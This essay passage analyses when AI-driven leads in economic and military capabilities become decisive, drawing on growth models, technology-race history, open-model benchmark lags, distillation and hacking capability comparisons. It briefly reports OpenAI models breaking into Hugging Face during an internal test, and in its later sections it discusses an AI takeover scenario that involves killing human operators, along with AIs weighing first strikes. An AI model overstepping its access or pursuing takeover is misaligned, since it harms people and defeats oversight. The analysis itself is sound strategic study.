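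Growth must eventually stop, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space before its growth stops. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after every country had the same technology.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at the American research organisation RAND, presents the most complete model of when leads grow. It defines a country's economic advantage as decisive when its lead reinforces itself, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time.

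The model has a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them:

- The *technology gap* is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The *deployment gap* is the difference in how widely their economies use it.
- The *hardware gap* is the difference in their capacity to run it.

Together with differences in other capital, these gaps determine how much richer the leader is. Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower imitates and invests, but several feedback loops can counteract this. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, which encourages even wider use. Higher income pays for more hardware, which also allows wider use. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly.

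While hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has worn off, two equations describe the first two gaps:

x′ = px + βz

z′ = ρx + qz

- *x* and *z* are the technology and deployment gaps, and *x′* and *z′* are how fast they change per year. Both gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means that the leader is twice as good.
- *p* and *q* measure what each gap does on its own. If *p* is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years. If *p* is positive, the gap widens by itself.
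- *β* is how much wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how much better technology widens its use.

If *p* and *q* are both negative, the lead fades unless *β* × *ρ* is larger than *p* × *q*. For example, suppose *p* and *q* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a tiny initial lead grows. Sytsma calls this route to a growing lead the development flywheel. In practice the leader soon runs short of hardware, and its lead then lasts only if it can turn its extra income into new hardware fast enough. When it can, the shortage protects its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to keep up. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

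Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of between three months and two years, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. A lead counted as extreme if the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

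| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded. It mainly increased how much the lead grew in the runs where it did grow. In the runs where the lead grew without becoming extreme, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

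The high share of extreme outcomes depends heavily on the range of values assumed for *p*. Any positive *p* makes the technology gap widen by itself, which guarantees that the lead grows. Sytsma drew *p* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have had a positive value. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs, about 5%, ended in an extreme outcome, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. Had Sytsma considered only negative values of *p*, the main finding would have been that leads rarely become extreme.

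The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a chain of guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the economy and that the follower cannot copy a quarter of that half. If the follower could copy everything, this source of growth would be zero.

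The follower also had less time when the technology gap widened by itself. According to Sytsma's shorter summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the extreme gap took a median of about 10 years to appear in those runs and about 14.5 years in the others. Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its expansion once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of this response prevented the extreme gap in 93% of the runs without a self-widening technology gap, but in only 12% of the runs with one. Acting earlier helped in both groups.

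Sytsma lists many simplifications in his model, including that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its owners' control, that there are no third countries or alliances, and that the strength of each loop never changes. He notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at some very large size. Because the strengths are fixed, the model also can't represent the fourth premise. With a positive *p*, a large technology gap keeps widening at the same percentage rate, however hard the next ideas have become. And since each economy produces a single good, no country in the model can be far ahead in hacking but behind in submarines.

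An income gap also doesn't show how long the follower would need to close it. Becoming 100 times as rich takes between six and seven doublings. That is about 130 years for an economy that doubles every 20 years, but less than seven months for one that doubles every month, as Davidson's company would have to.

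## How rivals catch up in different domains

Sytsma had to guess how much of a leader's progress a follower could copy, and his results depended heavily on that guess. He used one figure for the whole economy, although some kinds of expertise spread in an afternoon and others take decades.

### What a follower has to copy

Suppose one of two bakeries starts selling good croissants and the other wants to do the same. The recipe is a *written idea*, so anyone who obtains it can read it in five minutes, and a photograph of it is as useful as the original.

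*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by practice and can't easily write down, such as how to feel with your hands that butter is about to melt. To catch up, a rival has to practise too or hire someone who already has it.

The croissants may also depend on equipment and suppliers, such as a machine that rolls dough evenly and a dairy that makes unusually dry butter. If the dairy sells all its butter to the first bakery, the rival can know exactly how the croissants are made and still be unable to make them.

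Most capabilities need written knowledge, tacit knowledge and physical infrastructure in different proportions. A mathematical proof relies almost entirely on written knowledge. The intensive care nurses' ability to spot infections was tacit until researchers interviewed them. A submarine fleet needs shipyards, however good the drawings are.

### Half price for known ideas

In the earlier example, a capability needs fifty ideas, each 10% harder to find than the one before. If each project puts in 100 units of effort a year, the leader needs 11.6 years, and a follower that has to rediscover everything stays as far behind in time as it started. Now suppose the follower can copy, and that copying an idea the leader already has takes half the effort of discovering it. The follower can then get all fifty in 5.8 years.

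A follower that starts less than 5.8 years late therefore catches up before the leader reaches the threshold. If it starts three years late, it catches up after another three years, when both projects have 43 ideas. From then on it has nothing left to copy, and each new idea takes it as much effort as it takes the leader. A follower that starts eight years late doesn't catch up in time, but it crosses the threshold only 2.2 years after the leader.

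The result depends heavily on the price of copying:

| Price of a known idea | Years to copy all fifty | The follower draws level if it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | less than 10.5 years late |
| 50% | 5.8 | less than 5.8 years late |
| 90% | 10.5 | less than 1.2 years late |

Most of the effort the follower saves is on the last ten ideas, which took the leader 721 units and take the follower half that, about 360. So the rising difficulty of ideas protects a leader mainly against rivals who have to find those ideas themselves.

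The example assumes that the follower can copy an idea as soon as the leader has it. If every idea took a year to leak, a follower that only copied would always be at least a year behind. The newest ideas may also take the most work to copy, because no textbook explains them yet.

### Lags in past technology races

Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. He gives rough figures for the nearest rival's lags, and China's lags are calculated from his dates.

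| Technology | Nearest rival's lag | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 19 years |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | 15 years |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 13 years |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 12 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months | 37 years |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. For intercontinental missiles, he seems to count from when they entered service, since the first test was in 1957.

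The shortest lags are weak evidence of how easy copying is, because the two superpowers were building large rockets at the same time and neither had to wait for the other to succeed. The longest lags are also hard to interpret, because a country may not have tried. China had a fusion bomb three years after its first fission bomb but did not send anybody into space until 2003.

Some of Bostrom's older examples show more clearly what rivals copied. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. The expedition gained both the girls' know-how and the eggs themselves, which no description could have replaced.

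Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British government cryptographers discovered its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

Bostrom adds that a demonstration can help rivals by showing them that something is possible, even if they learn nothing about the method. But he doubts that followers always benefit more as they fall further behind. A racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. Similarly, a laggard may be unable to use the leader's latest advances because they rely on earlier ones it never mastered.

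He also thinks a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. In the discussion under Katja Grace's notes on this chapter, one reader asked why someone with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might be written for different computers. For today's AI, these delays would probably be short. A model is a file, so a rival that stole one could use it almost immediately if it had enough suitable chips, though improving it would take more knowledge.

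### Bombs, battleships and stealth fighters

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and compared national programmes to examine how much tacit knowledge goes into nuclear weapons. If all the know-how were on paper, later countries should have needed less time than the first, but most needed more. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain took about five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union took four, even with detailed information from spies.

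Nuclear weapons designers described their work as a matter of judgement that newcomers learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the designers died without successors, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

The comparison between countries suggests that tacit knowledge mattered, but it doesn't separate its effect from other causes of delay. Much of the time went into building plants to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and few governments could spend as freely as the United States did during the war. The designers' own accounts are better evidence that judgement mattered.

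Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become harder to imitate because they have become more complex. As the number of components grows, they can interfere with one another in many more ways, and engineers learn to deal with this mostly through experience. In 1906, Britain's *Dreadnought* made every earlier battleship obsolete, but Germany, whose industry already made most of what was needed, had comparable ships within about three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's closest equivalent, the J-20, followed about twelve years later despite extensive spying, and the first ones flew with Russian engines because China's own were not ready.

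Not every lead in weapons is now safe for a decade. A technological lead lasts as long as rivals are slow to copy it, but the military advantage it gives may end sooner. For example, an opponent may not need an equally good fighter if it can build enough missiles to destroy its rival's airfields.

### The machine that prints chips

Chip lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, combines all the obstacles to copying. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. A laser makes the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips from these machines reached the market in 2019. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell the machines to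 China.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make advanced chips. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

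If China produces working chips in 2030, as forecast, it will have taken about five years to get there from a prototype, compared with ASML's 18. Copying would then be much faster than inventing, even in one of the hardest domains. The team got some of the tacit knowledge it needed by hiring people who already had it. It had more trouble with the precision optics, because it could not buy them from Zeiss. China would still arrive 11 years after ASML, which has kept improving its machines.

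Chinese AI companies still depended on foreign chips in November 2026. Some rent American-designed processors in data centres abroad, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

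### How far behind AI followers are in each domain

AI models are easy to copy, unlike the know-how and computers needed to train them. In measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, depending on the domain.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In long attacks on simulated networks, it was almost seven months behind. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

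CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports newer results and includes a spatial reasoning test based on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| What the test measures | Source | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
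| Several domains combined | CAISI | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking overall | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The differences in this table are small, and they partly come from the choice of tests and models. CAISI's raw scores show much bigger differences between domains. They are percentages, and higher is better:

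| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics for advanced school students | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Software, public test | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Software, private test | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| Building an attack from a known flaw | 21 | 41 | 57 |

All three models get nearly everything right on that mathematics test, so it can't show how far apart they are or whether China has caught up. Harder problems might reveal a large gap.

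The two software tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 is 6 to 15 points behind on the public test and more than 35 points behind on the private one. A developer can practise for a public test, and its questions may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. DeepSeek's published test results put its V4 model about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI (2026) estimated eight months.

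Some of what looks like catching up is therefore catching up on the tests. This also makes it hard to interpret the headline in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which puts the difference in performance at around 3%. When scores are close to 100%, a three-point difference could represent a few weeks or a year. Results that developers choose themselves are better at ranking rivals than at measuring distance. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

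The followers manage this with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the fifty-idea example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's resources can keep pace only if copying an idea takes at most a tenth of the resources needed to discover it. Real followers have roughly kept pace, so either copying takes them very few resources or Anthropic's extra spending has produced fewer ideas than the ratio suggests. Both are probably true, since a company with many customers needs much of its computing power to serve them.

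### The dispute over distillation

Rivals can copy a stronger model cheaply through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies that are short of computers because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

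Distillation also lets rivals acquire tacit knowledge without hiring the experts who have it. When an American company pays bankers or doctors to correct its model, the model learns some of their judgement. A rival can then pick up that judgement by training its own model on the first model's answers.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is common around the world and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing ones. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Anthropic also says Chinese rivals are closing in rapidly through unauthorised distillation, and it wants tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US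 hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

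Both sides have an interest in how they answer the question of whether distillation explains Chinese companies' progress. American companies have a stronger case for protection if it does, while Chinese companies deserve more of the credit if it doesn't.

The best evidence so far comes from what happened when copying became harder. Z.ai planned to release a very large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This suggests that Z.ai relied to some extent on training its models on answers from American ones. But that month it also released GLM-5.4, which has a new design. Z.ai says this design lets a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) match models three or four times as large. If that is even roughly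 true, Z.ai also has good ideas of its own.

The new chip rule will make it harder to tell how much the safeguards matter, because both could slow Chinese developers. Comparing domains could help separate the two effects, since a shortage of computers should slow progress nearly everywhere, while better safeguards should matter most where followers depend on answers from American models.

Hacking may already be a domain where distillation, or training on another model's answers, does little to help rivals catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's model is so far behind at the hardest hacking tasks. American developers block many hacking requests, which would leave a rival with few good answers to copy. But there are other possible explanations, including that Moonshot cared less about hacking than about writing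 software.

Even perfect distillation wouldn't put a follower ahead of the leader. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In the fifty-idea example, the follower reaches this point when it has caught up and has nothing left to copy.

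### Two factoring records in 16 days

Much of the internet's security has relied on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The public record for numbers in a well-known set of challenges had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of the company's AI agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, PostQuantum.com reported.

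Each record took about 2.6 times as much computing as the previous one, according to the usual formula for how the work grows. Cognition's lead lasted 16 days, and Anthropic then beat Cognition's record by more than Cognition had beaten the old one.

Cognition had little that a rival would have struggled to get. Both companies' agents adapted existing open-source software and ran it on idle machines. Weis may not have copied Lu, since he could well have started before Lu announced his result. If so, the short lag is more like the one between the superpowers' rockets than a delay caused by imitation. Two companies with similar agents, the same public software and enough processors got their results at nearly the same time.

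The relevant barrier in this domain is now equipment. An actor without such processors could read the same software and still be unable to set a record, but Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

### The lead in finding software flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a more impressive lead in April 2026, but it was brief. AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that month since its testing began. This suggests that OpenAI was at most a few weeks behind.

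In CAISI's July scores, OpenAI had matched Anthropic on hacking puzzles but not on building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the puzzles, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks, at 57% to 41%.

The next group of rivals took longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, released in July, completed it in one of ten.

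A second test suggests that Kimi K3 was probably not close behind, despite its single success three months after the April jump. The test gives partial credit for progress towards 41 attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit, so it had learned a good deal of the domain, but it never reached the capability threshold that matters most to attackers, which is being able to take over the target. The best American models reached that threshold in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

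By October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. In July, CAISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, and AISI had estimated four to seven. The tests differ, so these figures don't show whether the gap has grown, but AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models could repeat the April jump.

Most of these tests measure how well models exploit software flaws, not how well they find new ones. There is less direct evidence about discovery. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed flaws after Claude Mythos appeared and takes it as a sign that AI is finding them at scale.

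A lead in finding software security flaws is unusual because using it responsibly gives part of it away. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker can publish a fix, and anyone can learn from the fix where the flaw was. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The model didn't have to find the flaws itself. However, each attack is worthless once users have installed the fix, so the follower's gain is temporary.

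An attacker who keeps flaws secret may still lose them if somebody else finds and reports them. To keep a lasting lead, the attacker would need to find new flaws faster than defenders with similar models could remove them.

### Growing secrecy

Slowing down rivals is one of several reasons AI companies have to keep their most capable models to themselves. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* says only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking. The main purpose of this restriction is to prevent attacks, but it also leaves fewer places where a rival could collect the models' answers.

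When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. If that is the real reason, Anthropic must think that rivals could learn at least some of the know-how from a written account, and that at least one of them has the computers to use it.

The company may be overcautious, and outsiders can't check. Still, it gave up some credibility by withholding the evidence for a striking result, so the redaction probably wasn't just for show.

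Other information has become more public. OpenAI and Anthropic both published pretraining loss curves in November 2026, although OpenAI left out how much computing power it used. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the leaders can study their followers' work for free. As in Kokotajlo's model, a secretive leader can add other people's public ideas to its private ones.

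Secrecy can also make the measured lags shorter than the real ones, because evaluators mostly compare models that companies have released. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models immediately. A public lag of four months would then be a real lag of seven. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the data-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was more capable, so OpenAI apparently had a better model than the one its rivals could examine.

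A company can hide a method more easily than the fact that it works. METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which gives other developers a reason to look for whatever Anthropic found. Anthropic can remove a paragraph from a report, but the researchers who did the work remember it, and competitors may later hire some of them, as happened to ASML.

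## Whether leads in separate capabilities add up to one advantage

Rivals catch up within months in some domains and need a decade or more in others, so different actors will often lead in different capabilities. In his last reply to the four-premise argument, in the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo suggested that this unevenness might not matter. If taking over the world requires many capabilities, the jumps in each might average out "thanks to law of large numbers". The ability to take over would then grow smoothly, and rival factions would have it in roughly equal measure. He wasn't sure ("Or not. Idk") but thought it important to model.

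### What averaging does to a lead

Suppose two projects are equally good overall, and chance determines which one leads in each capability and by how much, with a typical lead of 10 points. If the leads are independent, a project that leads in hacking is no more likely to lead in chip design, so its leads in some capabilities partly cancel its deficits in others. One project's average lead over the other across *n* capabilities is then typically 10 ÷ √n points, which is 5 points for four capabilities and 2 points for 25.

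If the leads are correlated, less of the luck cancels. When *r* is the correlation between any two of the leads, the typical average lead is

10 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

| Number of capabilities | Independent leads | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 2 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred capabilities average out only slightly better than four.

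Averaging across capabilities also removes only the differences due to luck. Suppose one project would be 5 points ahead in every capability without luck, and luck typically shifts that gap by 10 points in either direction. If luck follows a bell curve, the better project leads in any given capability 69% of the time, but its average over 25 independent capabilities is ahead more than 99% of the time. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works for rivals that start out evenly matched. When one rival is slightly better at everything, having more capabilities to compare makes its overall lead more certain.

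Leading in every capability is much harder than leading on average. With three equal rivals and six independent capabilities, a particular rival leads in all six with probability (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. Any of the three could do this, so the chance that one of them does is 1 in 243. But if a single factor, such as computing power, decides all six, some rival always leads in all of them. If two independent factors decide three capabilities each, the chance is 1 in 3.

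Partial dominance is common even without a shared factor. When the six capabilities are independent, one rival leads in at least four of them 30% of the time.

### Three ways for capabilities to combine

Averaging capabilities assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Economists used to make a similar assumption about public goods, treating the amount provided as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts.

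Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of its wall, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, extra height elsewhere is useless. And if the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

The same rules can describe how one actor's capabilities combine. Here are invented scores out of ten for three projects:

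| Capability | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Persuasion | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Strategy | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Weapons research | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Manufacturing | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Logistics | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total strength** | **39** | 34 | 25 |
| **Weakest link** | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| **Strongest single capability** | 8 | 6 | **10** |

Each rule picks a different winner.

*Total strength* suits contests in which one resource can replace another, such as economic competition or a long war of attrition. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* ranks countries this way, weighting semiconductors at 35%, AI at 25%, biotechnology at 20%, space at 15% and quantum technology at 5%. The United States comes first. This weighted sum lets a high biotechnology score offset a low semiconductor score, even though strength in biotechnology can't make up for poor chip-making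 in a real factory. The Belfer Center also notes that no country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips.

The *weakest link* matters when every part of a plan has to work. A disarming nuclear strike is like this, because the attacker has to deal with submarines, mobile launchers and bunkers all at once. An AI takeover is also like this if the AI must run its own power stations after killing the people who operated them. If an actor has an independent 50% chance of being good enough at each capability, its chance of being good enough at all of them is 1 in 64 for six capabilities and 1 in 4,096 for twelve.

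The *strongest single capability* matters when one success is enough. The same actor has at least one of the six capabilities 63 times out of 64. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a conflict in which the attacker needs to win on only one front and the defender has to hold them all. With enough fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero even if each front is easier to defend than to attack, and defenders sometimes surrender without a fight. Nuclear deterrence reverses these roles, since one surviving submarine may be enough for the defender.

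So Kokotajlo's averaging applies only when power depends on total strength. Under the weakest-link rule, power may be evenly shared because nobody has much of it, but it can still grow in jumps. If Alder raises its logistics from 2 to 7, its weakest link also rises from 2 to 7, and it goes from last place to far ahead. Under the strongest-single rule, jumps in different capabilities don't cancel out, and each additional capability gives somebody another chance to make a decisive jump.

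A reader of Kokotajlo's original post thought that two actors might have a decisive advantage at the same time, and compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union both having arsenals large enough to cause extinction. The arsenals aren't a very good example, since they let each side destroy the other but not rule it. But if one capability is enough to win, Alder with its weapons or Cedar with its hackers might win by striking first. The reader expected several AIs to have such opportunities at different times and not use them, because none would be sure of winning.

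### Broad and tall advantages

We can now define broad and tall advantages more exactly. An actor's *gap* in a capability is its score minus a rival's.

The *breadth* of an advantage over a rival is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by the importance of that capability:

breadth = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here *g* is the gap in each capability and *w* is its weight. If all the weights are 1, Alder's breadth is 5 against Birch and 14 against Cedar. An advantage is broad if its breadth is large and spread over many capabilities, none of which would be enough to win alone.

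The *height* of an advantage compares the gap in one capability with the gap that would be enough to win using that capability alone:

height = g ÷ t

The height of an advantage is *g*/*t*, where *g* is the lead over the best rival in that capability and *t* is the lead needed for the advantage to be decisive. An advantage is therefore decisive when its height reaches 1. Cedar leads in hacking, 3 points ahead of Alder, who is second. If a 2-point lead would let Cedar shut down everybody else's weapons, its advantage has a height of 1.5. Birch leads by 3 points in logistics, but its *t* is infinite and its height is zero because no lead in logistics can win a war without something to deliver.

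Rivals that haven't caught up can still reduce the height of an advantage by raising *t*. If they disconnect their weapons from outside networks, Cedar may need a gap of 6 points, which would reduce the height of its advantage to 0.5. Breadth is harder to counter because rivals have no single weakness to fix.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told the US Senate about two dangers. One was a "wonder weapon", such as an AI that finds flaws in enemy computer systems so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The other was a systemic shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AI at scale, for example because finding becomes easier than hiding.

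A paper from OpenAI on international security favours broad advantages over narrow ones, arguing that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. This may be right about which countries became great powers, but it is weaker evidence about world domination, since no great power has ruled the world by either means.

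### What ties leads together

Computing power, money and skilled people are useful in almost every domain, so an actor with more of them should lead in many domains at once. A comparison of countries seems to confirm this. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* counts papers that rank among the most-cited 10% in their field. Between 2021 and 2025, China published more of these papers than any other country in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous five-year period. If China and the United States were equally likely to lead in each technology, independently of the other technologies, the chance that either country would lead in at least 69 would be less than 1 in 500 trillion.

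The Belfer Center also found one country ahead everywhere, but it was the United States, which led China and Europe in all five sectors.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Paper counts indicate where a country is focusing its research, which may affect its capabilities years later. The Belfer index includes money, security and other factors. It counts economic resources and human capital in every sector, so its design partly explains why a rich country with many researchers scores well in all of them. Neither result measures how strongly working capabilities are correlated, but both make it hard to believe that those capabilities are independent.

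AI systems that score well on one test already tend to score well on others. An AI that speeds up research in every field would make a lead in one capability even more likely to come with leads in others. The speedup would be smaller in fields where research has to wait for experiments.

A shared factor gives nobody a large lead if rivals have similar amounts of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level on a combined model score in November, with computing commitments of $895 billion and $750 billion. The United Nations University reported that in March six developers were within 25 Elo points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of these votes. The votes measure what people like more than what the models can do, but it is hard to see a decisive advantage in a lead that small.

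### What keeps leads apart

Specialisation has the opposite effect. An actor that puts its best researchers on hacking has fewer of them for biology, so a large lead in one capability tends to come with a deficit elsewhere. If three projects had equal budgets and every unit of spending bought one point in some capability, their totals would be identical however they spent the money. Uneven leads would then cancel completely, which is better for Kokotajlo's argument than if the leads were independent.

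AI companies have specialised to some extent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models in eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported in mid-November that, on Arena, Google was first overall, Anthropic was strongest in agents and front-end web coding, and Chinese developers did well in video.

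The split in leads between countries is wider when we include physical capabilities such as manufacturing. Better models can design a factory quickly, but someone still has to build it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that China was still installing more industrial robots than the United States, while the best American AI models were slightly ahead of China's.

Tom Davidson, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, gives an economic reason to expect the lead in AI and the lead in manufacturing to remain in different countries. If American companies had vastly better AI, they would earn the most by selling its services wherever there were workers and machines to direct, which is mostly outside the United States. American AI might show German workers how to build robots with their existing machines, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI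 companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

Kokotajlo was less reassured, and replied in a discussion of the essay that European colonisers also built factories and railways on other people's land. He expected that a company with a large enough lead would sell only its second-best AI and keep the best for itself.

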